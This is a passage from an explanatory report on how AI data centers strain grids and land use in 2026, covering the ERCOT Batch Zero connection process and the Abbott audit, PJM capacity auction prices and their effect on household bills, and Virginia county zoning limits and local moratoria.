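- **Studied load** consists of projects that are partway through. They may receive all the power they asked for, some of it, or none until a later batch.
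- **Excluded load** has to wait for a later batch.

Under the June timetable, ERCOT would tell applicants their class on August 7 and, in spring 2027, how much power they could have. Developers would have until June 2027 to provide financial security and prove they control their sites, and ERCOT would publish a final plan for new transmission lines that fall. Batch Zero requests would become commitments about a year after the process began.

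Developers can improve their chances of connecting by making fewer demands on the grid. A campus with its own gas turbines or solar panels needs less transmission capacity. A developer can also connect before all the new lines are ready if it lets ERCOT reduce its consumption whenever nearby lines are overloaded. This arrangement is voluntary and meant for routine use, unlike the emergency powers in SB 6.

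The studies also test whether a data center could destabilize the grid. Its equipment may disconnect almost instantly when the voltage dips, to protect the computers. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation. In June, ERCOT found that four groups of large users could together drop more than 3.2 GW during a disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier. ERCOT therefore wants detailed electrical models of each site, and a project with deficient models can lose its place in the batch.

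The effect of the entry requirements is clearest at Oncor, which owns power lines around Dallas and in West Texas. Oncor had requests for 298 GW in mid-2026, up from 289 GW three months earlier. The forecast it sent ERCOT earlier in the year, before the Batch Zero criteria came out, included about 127 GW of qualifying load. On August 6, executives told analysts that about 44 GW had qualified for Batch Zero, Utility Dive reported. That is 35% of the forecast and 15% of the requests.

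In Houston, the utility CenterPoint expected about 14 GW of projects to be eligible for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). The two companies' eligible projects total 58 GW, or 64% of the state's record peak demand. Batch Zero has made the figures much smaller, but they are still very large for a single grid.

The cut at Oncor resembles the one in Ohio, where signed contracts came to 19% of the original requests. But the Ohio customers have agreed to pay for their capacity, while the Texas developers have only qualified for a study and can still withdraw before they post security. The other 254 GW of requests at Oncor could return, since developers can apply again when the next batch opens in summer 2027. Oncor's $47.5 billion capital plan includes no spending for Batch Zero projects, and its parent company,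 Sempra, does not expect to add any until at least 2027.

### Governor Abbott's audit

On August 3, four days before applicants were due to learn their class, Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. He told ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to stop approving connections for data centers until it was finished, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Developers would have to disclose:

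- who owns the project and how it is financed;
- what public incentives it receives;
- how much power and water it expects to use;
- what generators and cooling technology it will have;
- what it will do about its effects on the surrounding community.

Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that ERCOT could refuse to connect applicants that did not comply.

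SB 6 and Batch Zero mainly test whether a developer is serious and whether the grid can serve the project. The audit also covers what the public would give up in water and subsidies, which ERCOT's technical review had not included. Other places have gone further by banning new data centers locally, but Abbott's order covered a grid that serves most of Texas.

Observers disagreed about how much the audit would matter. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Policy experts doubted that it would curb growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*), and industry leaders praised it. Sempra's chief executive, Jeff Martin, linked the order to the November elections and public concern about the cost of living, and said a somewhat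 longer process would be worthwhile if it produced lasting rules.

According to Interconnection.fyi, ERCOT required developers of sites of 75 megawatts or more to document that they met the entry requirements for Batch Zero, and it also required computing sites of 25 megawatts or more to answer a survey about their impact on the state and its communities. About 300 data centers were going through Batch Zero, and ERCOT knew of another 157 medium-sized data centers and crypto mines, which would need almost 8.8 gigawatts. The survey would go to more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

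The pause held back speculative projects, but it most immediately affected 17 large ones, mostly data centers, that needed only approval to energize. They were due to come online in late 2026 and grow over about five years to a combined peak of 6.6 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026). At full size, they would use more power than all the large users that ERCOT observed operating in July.

ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline, and the commission excused the delay. On September 3, ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). Many developers then had a provisional place in the batch but no assurance of power. A project could still lose its place if it failed verification, did not correct its electrical models or needed an exception that regulators refused.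 Developers had only three business days to dispute a reclassification, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

### Where the audit stood in December

ERCOT aimed to file its audit report with the commission by December 10, 2026, a week before the commissioners' monthly meeting. On December 1, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* still listed the sworn statements that developers and utilities had to submit before ERCOT would issue final classifications. The audit had not been published by December 7, when The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that it was expected that week.

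By then the order had been in force for four months. It will affect Batch Zero for longer, because ERCOT has said it cannot finish the study by its original target of April 9, 2027. In August it could not yet give a new date. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, says state lawmakers could add to the delay when they meet in early 2027.

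## Electricity prices: the PJM capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Ohio and Virginia. Expected data centers can raise other customers' bills before they open, because PJM includes them in its demand forecast, pays power plants to be ready for that demand, and spreads the cost over everyone who uses the grid.

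### How an auction sets one price for everyone

Power plants in PJM sell both electricity and capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand is highest. An owner receives capacity payments even in weeks when the plant doesn't run. PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, though the July 2026 auction took place only about 23 months before the year it covered.

Before each auction, PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June and adds a reserve in case plants break down. Owners then offer their capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough. It pays every accepted bidder the price of the most expensive offer it accepted.

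Suppose a small region needs 1,000 megawatts. Plant owners offer 900 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day, another 100 at $50, and 50 from an old plant at $300. The grid operator accepts the $30 and $50 offers and pays $50 for every megawatt, or $50,000 a day. Then a planned data center raises the forecast by 4%, to 1,040 megawatts. The operator now needs the old plant too, so the price of every megawatt rises to $300 and the daily bill rises more than sixfold, to $312,000. The data center pays $12,000 of that, and existing customers pay the other $300,000 for the same 1,000 megawatts that used to cost them $50,000.

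Most of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that were already running. A new plant built in time and offering its capacity at $150 would lower the price to $150, but a large plant takes years to plan, connect and build. If the forecast rose to 1,100 megawatts, the region would be short of capacity at any price.

PJM's real auctions are more complicated, but the basic effect is the same. PJM will pay more per megawatt when supply is short, and prices can differ between areas if power lines cannot carry enough electricity into one of them.

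### Auction results since 2024

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists prices and reserves for each year:

| Auction | Year covered, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price | Reserve (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | 18.9% (18.6%) |
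| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The capacity price rose more than ninefold in July 2024. The next three auctions ended at a price ceiling, so they do not show how high the price would have gone without one. The auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have private contracts that protect them from the auction price.

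PJM aims to have enough capacity to expect a shortage only once in ten years. The December 2025 auction fell 6,517 megawatts short of that target, and the July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short. They were the first auctions in which PJM as a whole missed its target, according to PJM (2026). A shortfall leaves smaller reserves for a heat wave or a series of breakdowns, though it does not mean that blackouts will happen.

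High prices have brought in little new supply. In July 2026, PJM bought 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, about a thirteenth of the shortfall. PJM's simulation of the auction without a price ceiling showed that the price would have risen to $554.72, or $776.69 around Chicago, and the total cost by $13.3 billion, for only 77 more megawatts. The simulation reused owners' bids from the actual auction, and a higher price might have attracted others. Even so, it is strong evidence that money alone could not have closed the shortfall by 2028.

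Supply is tight partly because plants have closed. About 15 GW of generation has retired in PJM's territory since 2022, Power Magazine reports, while PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW. Investors also hesitate to build plants because they do not know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its market, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

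### How much of the cost data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of an auction by calculating what it would have cost with them removed from the demand forecast. RTO Insider reports that the difference was $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total in July 2024. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put it at $6.5 billion for December 2025. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives $6.3 billion for July 2026 and $29.4 billion for all four auctions, or 46.2% of their total cost. That leaves about $7.3 billion for July 2025.

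| Auction | Data centers in the forecast | Already part of PJM's load | Cost attributed to them | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 7.9 GW | 3.3 GW | $9.3bn | 63% |
| July 2025 | 12.0 GW | 4.1 GW | $7.3bn | 45% |
| December 2025 | 17.1 GW | 4.1 GW | $6.5bn | 40% |
| July 2026 | 21.5 GW | 5.0 GW | $6.3bn | 38% |

Most of the data center load in these forecasts is growth PJM expects. In July 2026, only 5.0 of the 21.5 GW was already part of its load. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for the December 2025 auction to data centers not yet built. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

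Forecast data center demand almost tripled over the four auctions, so the falling share in the last column does not mean that data centers are putting less pressure on the market. Once the price reaches its ceiling, more demand increases the shortage instead of the price.

The monitor's method cannot account for how plant owners would have behaved without the data centers. Some might have closed old plants sooner, which would have pushed the price back up. The method also does not separate AI from other uses of data centers.

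Data centers were not the only cause. In July 2024, PJM introduced a stricter way of rating each plant's expected reliability. The monitor estimated that this added about $4.4 billion, Utility Dive reported. That figure cannot simply be added to the $9.3 billion, because in a tight market, removing either cause alone would lower the price sharply.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and electricity, puts most of the blame on PJM. Its paper *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in the model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because data centers added most of the new demand, while PJM's rules determined how much capacity it had to buy and how much everyone paid for it.

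### What reached household bills

Customers start paying an auction price when the year it covers begins. The price jump in the July 2024 auction therefore reached them in June 2025, and the July 2026 price will apply from June 2028. PJM has already set prices through May 2029, and its customers would owe them even if companies stopped proposing data centers tomorrow.

The monitor compared wholesale costs, which suppliers pay before adding local delivery and other charges. These averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up 50% from $76.16 a year earlier, while electricity use grew only 2.5%. Energy accounted for 61% of the cost increase, much of it because prices were extremely high in January. Capacity accounted for 34%, as its cost tripled from $6.39 to $19.61 per megawatt-hour.

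Without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions, wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per megawatt-hour, about $11 less than it did. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference is roughly $10 a month if its supplier passes on the average cost in full. Actual charges vary because some suppliers have long-term contracts or their own power plants, and many divide capacity costs according to customers' use at peak times.

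That estimate leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, says data centers have raised both, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). SemiAnalysis says residents' power bills have risen by about 20%, but that figure includes everything else that affects a bill, so the whole increase should not be attributed to AI.

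This is direct evidence that data centers compete with households for electricity. Households have not lost power as a result, but they pay more for the same supply and face a higher risk of shortages. On September 1, 2026, the federal government issued an emergency order that lets PJM call on backup generators as a last resort (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

### When a large customer can lower rates

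The argument for data centers is that many of a grid's costs are fixed, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share of them. A utility has to maintain its lines and substations however much electricity flows through them.

For example, a utility might spend $1 billion a year on its network and deliver 10 million megawatt-hours, at an average cost of $100 each. A data center that uses another 2 million megawatt-hours and needs new equipment costing $50 million a year would lower the average to $87.50. If the new equipment cost $300 million a year, the average would rise to about $108. The break-even point is $200 million, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate. Other customers benefit when a new customer pays more than the extra cost of serving it.

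PJM's transmission costs show a small effect of this kind. Total costs rose 8.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but costs per megawatt-hour rose only 5.6% because customers used more electricity. If use had stayed at its 2025 level while spending rose by the same amount, transmission would have cost $20.38 per megawatt-hour instead of $19.88. The saving was therefore 50 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with the $11 that data centers added through the capacity market. The comparison is rough because the 50 cents reflects only one year's growth in use, and by all customers rather than just data centers. Some of the extra transmission spending may also have been for data centers, in which case the saving was smaller.

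The argument is strongest where a grid has spare power plants and lines, and where the new customer stays long enough to pay for what the utility builds for it. A data center that can reduce its use at peak times is even cheaper to serve. PJM has too little generation, so the cost of extra capacity currently outweighs the saving from sharing the network's costs.

### Who should pay

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies pledged at the White House on March 4, 2026, that other customers would not pay for their data centers. Bowring says they cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its full share of the auction and still raise the price for everyone else. The data center in the example paid $12,000 and added $250,000 to other customers' costs.

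Tariffs like AEP Ohio's, which require minimum payments from large customers, make it less likely that other customers will pay for lines and substations that a data center never uses. They can also make forecasts more accurate by deterring speculative requests. But a minimum payment to a local utility does not stop a data center that opens from raising PJM's capacity price.

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would deal with that problem by taking new data centers out of the ordinary auction. A company opening one after June 1, 2026, would have to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid or buy capacity in a separate auction. Otherwise, it would have to accept cuts to its supply when power was short. A plant under contract would have to match the data center's use hour by hour, so solar panels alone would not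 qualify, but solar with batteries might.

The requirement for new plants matters because a data center that contracts with an existing plant takes that capacity away from everyone else. The drawback is that a company may finish its data center before the new power plant is ready, and would then have to wait or run with a less reliable supply. PJM is developing a plan called "Connect and Manage", which would let large customers connect if they reduce their use when the grid is under strain.

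A company can also build beside a power plant and draw little electricity from the wider grid. But Judy Chang, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM's rules, warned that such sites could shift transmission costs to other customers if they pay little toward those costs, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

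**Price caps.** The cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro. The monitor estimates that the cap reduced capacity costs by $13.1 billion in the July and December 2025 auctions. Adding PJM's estimate for July 2026 brings the total to about $26 billion. The cap protects households quickly, but it gives data centers the same discount and does nothing about the shortage. PJM acknowledges that the cap can also discourage investment. After the July 2026 auction, Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

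**Emergency procurement.** PJM's board proposed a one-time purchase of capacity from new plants to cover the 6,831-megawatt shortfall. PJM would sign contracts for up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's simulation of an auction without a ceiling produced almost exactly the same price, but for 138 GW of mostly existing capacity rather than about 7 GW of new capacity. The full purchase would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year, while lifting the ceiling would have added $13.3 billion in one year.

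The dispute is over who would pay that $1.4 billion. The monitor objects that other customers would bear the risk under PJM's proposal if a data center or its matching power plant were never built. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. FERC approved only part of the proposal because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

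### FERC's orders and the December auction

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for data centers and other large users. FERC wanted them to address:

- how they study applications for service;
- how they prevent large users from shifting costs to others, and how openly they report transmission costs;
- how they treat data centers that share a site with a power plant;
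- what service they offer customers who can reduce their use;
- how they study power plants built near large users.

The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation for existing and new customers. FERC gave them 60 days to respond on the rules, then extended that deadline to mid-November, according to Howland (2026).

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders do not change any operator's rules by themselves. The order to PJM also focuses on costs that large users may shift to other transmission customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Better transmission rules could make data centers pay for the power lines they need, but households would still share a capacity price with them.

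PJM scheduled its next auction for December 9 to 15, with a price ceiling of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). On November 27, the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction, arguing that PJM would otherwise buy capacity for data centers that might never be built. FERC had not decided by December 7 (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). If the auction goes ahead, it will set the price customers pay from June 2029 through May 2030.

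## Land: Virginia's counties and the American votes of 2026

Nobody votes on PJM's capacity price, but people have more say over land, because in most of the United States a city or county decides what companies may build and where. Northern Virginia, which lies inside PJM's territory, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, mainly in the suburban counties of Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax. Loudoun and Prince William tried for years to attract data centers before they began to restrict them. By late 2026, voters and many other local governments were also restricting them.

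### Building without a vote

A zoning code divides a county into districts and lists what owners may do with the land in each. If the code allows a use "by right", the owner can build without a vote by the elected board. Staff check the plans against the code, and Loudoun County says it must approve any by-right data center that meets the requirements. Other projects need a rezoning or a special permit, which involves public hearings and a vote that the applicant can lose.

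For about 25 years, Loudoun County let companies build data centers wherever its code allowed an office, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site summarizing a Datacenter Dynamics report. The county had 5 million square feet of data centers in 2013, according to GlobeSt's *Northern Virginia becomes hot data center hub* (2013). In September 2025, Buddy Rizer, who runs the county's economic development office, put the total at 43 million (Rizer, *Workloads Watts Where They Land*). The total grew about 20% a year over those twelve years.

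Even so, data centers occupied less than 3% of Loudoun's land. The county covers roughly 330,000 acres, so they took up less than 10,000.

Prince William County started later. PFM's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), a consultants' study, counted about 5.5 million square feet of data centers in operation and projected space for 35 million by mid-century. By January 2024 the county had 44 completed buildings and more than 4 million square feet under construction, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025).

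When a county board allows data centers by right, it approves the type of building once, and the number built then depends on how many companies want to come. Loudoun County made that decision long before anyone was building data centers for AI, and the rule stayed in force until 2025.

### Why the counties wanted them

Virginia counties tax the computers inside a data center as well as the land and the building. In fiscal year 2018, Loudoun County budgeted for $154.9 million in revenue from its tax on business computer equipment and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. In its 2027 budget, the county expects $1.3 billion from data centers, or 40% of all revenue.

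Tax revenue from data centers has kept other taxes down. Loudoun's property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. For a house assessed at $700,000, the difference is $3,360 a year, though rising assessments cancel out some of the saving. Data centers also add more to the county's tax base per square foot than other commercial buildings do. Rizer gives their average assessed value as $858 per square foot, compared with $258 for general commercial buildings and $182 for offices.

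Prince William wanted the same thing. Ann Wheeler, who chaired its board when it approved the largest project, says the county depended too heavily on taxing homes. The county budgeted about $65 million in revenue from data centers for fiscal 2020 and about $550 million for fiscal 2027.

Virginia also exempts data center equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about a thousand times the $1.54 million a year that the state first projected, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*.

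Virginia might not have collected all of that money without the exemption. In 2019, the state legislature's auditors concluded that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia otherwise, according to SDIA's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. If that were still true in 2025, the state would have collected only about $160 million more without it. But the estimate predates the AI boom, and companies that are short of sites and power may care less about sales tax than they did in 2019.

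Some residents worry about relying on one industry. The Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) urges the county to stop increasing its dependence on data center taxes and use any "excess" to reduce new debt. That dependence makes it much easier for Loudoun to refuse new data centers than to remove the existing ones, which provide two-fifths of its income.

### The Digital Gateway

The developers QTS and Compass Datacenters led the Digital Gateway, the largest project in Prince William. It began in late 2020, when landowners in Gainesville approached board members about selling to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), a summary of a Northern Virginia Magazine article.

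The project grew to roughly 2,100 acres and as many as 37 buildings, with 22 million square feet of floor space, four times that of all the data centers operating in the county in 2022. The site was next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, and the American Battlefield Trust says it included core battlefield land.

Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated that the complex would have needed 3 to 6 GW and said the plans showed 14 substations. Together, all the data centers Dominion served in 2025 drew 4 GW at the system's peak. Her estimate works out to 350 to 700 acres per gigawatt, compared with about 730 at the Stargate campus in Abilene, so it is plausible for a site of that size.

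The county had to approve the project twice. In November 2022, the board amended its comprehensive plan, which sets out how the county expects to use land in the long run. In December 2023, after a 27-hour meeting, it approved the rezonings that would let the developers build.

Opponents sued, and the Virginia Court of Appeals voided the rezonings in a case about whether the county had given the public proper notice. QTS appealed to the state Supreme Court but dropped the appeal in July 2026, as Soisson (2026) reported in *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*.

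A county can normally correct a faulty notice by advertising again and holding another vote. But by the time of the ruling, voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation says the new board would not have approved it, and that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project itself". The comprehensive plan amendment still stands, but anyone who wants to build there needs new rezonings.

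The Digital Gateway took about three years to go from an idea to an approved rezoning, and it failed about two and a half years later. That delay gave voters time to change the board before the developers had built anything they would have had to tear down.

### The counties tighten their rules

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun County's board voted 7–2 to end by-right approval for data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Each new one now needs a special exception, with hearings before both the planning commission and the board. The change was the first result of an effort begun in 2022, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. A second set of rules, on matters such as noise, building heights and on-site power generation, is due in 2027.

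The 2025 vote exempted 23 data centers that were in development but not yet built. Two supervisors later tried to bring those projects under the new rules. The board postponed that decision to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

In July 2026, the board asked staff to study a pause on new applications. Supervisor Juli Briskman said residents had "basically been begging us to do something", according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

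The county's lawyer, Leo Rogers, warned that Virginia law allows such pauses only in narrow circumstances, as the law firm Venable reported in *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). His example was Virginia Beach, which delayed building permits during a water crisis. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state gives them. Rogers also said a pause probably could not apply to projects that staff approve without a board vote.

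Loudoun County's board adopted its pause on data center applications on November 17, 2026, by seven votes to one with one abstention, and backdated it to September 15. The pause lasts 12 months from the earlier date, but only 10 remained when the board voted, which is why *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gives the shorter figure. The county had 33 active applications at the time: 10 for data centers, 13 for substations and 10 for both. Officials expect to need several more months to work through the backlog after the pause ends in September 2027.

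Loudoun already has 245 data centers built or under construction, and the pause does not affect them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that such a sudden change would create uncertainty and lead to lawsuits.

A county that blocks substations may leave residents living beside generators for longer. Vantage runs a data center in Sterling on gas turbines around the clock because Dominion had said it could not supply power until 2040. Neighbors have complained for months about the noise and emissions. On November 5, Loudoun's board voted 6–3 for a new substation nearby, after Dominion agreed to connect the campus in about two years so that Vantage could remove the turbines, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

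On July 7, days after QTS gave up on the Digital Gateway, Prince William County's board unanimously refused a plan change for another data center project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The county lost or refused about 4,100 acres of planned data centers within a week.

On September 22, the Prince William County board voted unanimously to end by-right, or automatic, approvals of data centers. It shrank a zone created in 2016 to attract data centers, and new projects outside the zone now generally need a special permit. The change does not apply to data centers that exist, are under construction or have an approved site plan, Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. The same night, the board rejected a Dominion substation. No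 supporter of the industry spoke during the public comments.

### Pauses in other states

According to S&P Global, New York became the first state to pause hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that major cloud companies use, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order in July 2026. Maine's legislature had passed a statewide halt in April, but New York's was the first to be issued.

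Most governors and state lawmakers were reluctant to follow. Local governments moved faster, and by August at least one city or county in most states had acted to pause construction, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*. Most of these pauses were meant to give officials time to write rules, so their lasting effect depends on those rules.

Maryland counties have more freedom than Virginia's because state law grants them home rule. In July, Prince George's County adopted a two-year pause on data center development, the longest in the state (Azha, 2026, *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*). Montgomery County started with six months and later passed an 18-month pause as a compromise between six months and two years (Washington Examiner, *DMV counties push for pause on data center construction*).

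How much a pause stops depends on its terms. The table compares the terms of Loudoun's pause with those of two others. The details come from EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026), WisPolitics, and Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

| Place | How long | What it stops | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 12 months from September 15, 2026 | Applications for data centers and substations that need a board vote | The board may make exceptions for grid reliability; projects exempted in 2025 keep their by-right status |
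| Dane County, Wisconsin | 18 months from June 4, 2026 | Accepting applications or granting zoning permits for hyperscale data centers | Covers only unincorporated areas, so cities and villages make their own rules |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Until June 30, 2027 | Rezoning and building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center | Covers only land within the city |

Edmond's terms are unusually broad because they also cover the expansion of existing data centers. Some other measures are much weaker. The Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause and then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5 on October 20. Boise paused "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications for any.

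### The November ballot

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026, with 41 scheduled for the November 3 election. Greenwood reported that voters had decided 47 measures by November 4, and that 46 of the results favored tighter control. In those 46, voters either passed a new restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged building.

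Some measures banned data centers outright, while others imposed a temporary pause, limited energy use or required a public vote before construction. A few only advised local officials to act. Residents of 21 Ohio municipalities used ballot measures or referendums to try to block proposed data centers, and a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped draft many of these measures. Supporters of construction won only in North Dakota, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers*, a Stateline article republished by Whalen (2026).

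Forty-six out of 47 is a remarkable result, but it does not show that 98% of American communities would vote the same way. Few places voted, and many of them did so because residents were already organizing against a project.

A national University of Massachusetts Amherst poll earlier in 2026 found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their own community. In a national NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result does not show how many voters were thinking about data centers and how many about AI itself.

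### What opponents object to

Campaigners mostly talk about energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland and other open space. In PJM's territory, data centers' effect on capacity prices did add roughly $10 a month to a typical household bill in early 2026. Other effects vary by project. Wheeler says the Digital Gateway would have used air cooling and needed little water, while the noise in Sterling comes from turbines that many data centers do not have.

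Secrecy is another complaint, and it can be enough to stop construction. In June 2025, the board of Botetourt County, in southwestern Virginia, discussed an agreement for a Google data center campus in closed session, then approved it 5–0 without public discussion. A resident living less than half a mile from the site sued on November 2, 2026, claiming that the published agenda had not disclosed the item.

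Three weeks later, a judge ruled that the board had broken the state's open-government law, according to All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026). He canceled the approvals the county had given since that meeting and ordered construction to stop. The board must hold a public hearing before it acts again, but it can still approve the project.

These reasons rarely include the danger that AI itself might pose. Pause to Protect Virginia, which campaigns for a statewide halt, organizes its case around communities, household costs, air, water and land. Memphis's draft law and the reasons Marshalltown, Iowa, gave for its four-month pause list concerns such as electricity demand, wastewater, traffic and noise. Some opponents may also fear AI, but they are asking local governments to deal with problems those governments have the power to regulate.

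These votes therefore limit AI's growth mostly as a side effect. A company could answer many of the objections by paying for its own power and using a quiet, well-screened building that needs little water, and it could still run the same AI models there.

### The case for building

Loudoun is the best evidence for the industry's main argument, that data centers pay for public services without adding many residents who use them. The county's economic development director says data center revenue helped the county put $1 billion into roads and build 36 schools over 15 years. Replacing that revenue, $1.3 billion a year, would require large tax increases or deep spending cuts.

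Other places may not do as well as Loudoun, which has about 250 data centers and taxes them heavily. A county with one campus might offer tax breaks to get it, and the county also has to live with the project's effects before it knows how much revenue will arrive.

Supporters also cite jobs, most of which are in construction, like the 3,000 or so at Abilene. A finished data center needs far fewer people. The Data Center Coalition says Loudoun's pause could harm employment and investment, which is most plausible for construction companies that depend on a steady supply of new projects.

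The national argument for data centers is that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for faster permits as part of a race for dominance in AI. A county board has little reason to give that argument much weight, because its residents would get the same national benefit from a data center in another state. If every county reasons that way, the country may build fewer data centers than most of its people want. It can also build more than they want if each county approves a project for the tax revenue and nobody considers the total.

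### Where refused projects go

Few figures separate projects that opponents stopped from those they only delayed. The count Fortune reported for 2025, 16 projects worth $64 billion, combines the two. A canceled project may also have been one of several sites a company was considering, as in the Texas queue, so a refusal does not always reduce how much the company builds.

QTS ended its plans for the Digital Gateway, and in October 2026 Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former university campus in Loudoun (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). There is no evidence that either company has built a replacement elsewhere. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, says that limited power and local opposition are pushing investment away from Northern Virginia toward Texas and the Midwest. He is describing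 the market as a whole, and power shortages might have moved much of the investment even without opposition.

Refusals so far seem to have changed where and when companies build more than how much. Between July and October 2026, as local pauses spread, the four companies with the largest budgets barely changed their spending forecasts for the year. But much of that money was for sites approved earlier, so any fall in construction caused by the 2026 votes might not appear until 2027 or later.

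Moving inland also does not guarantee easier approval. Texas paused new data center connections in August, and Ohio had some of the most active local campaigns in the November election.

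## One campus: Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana

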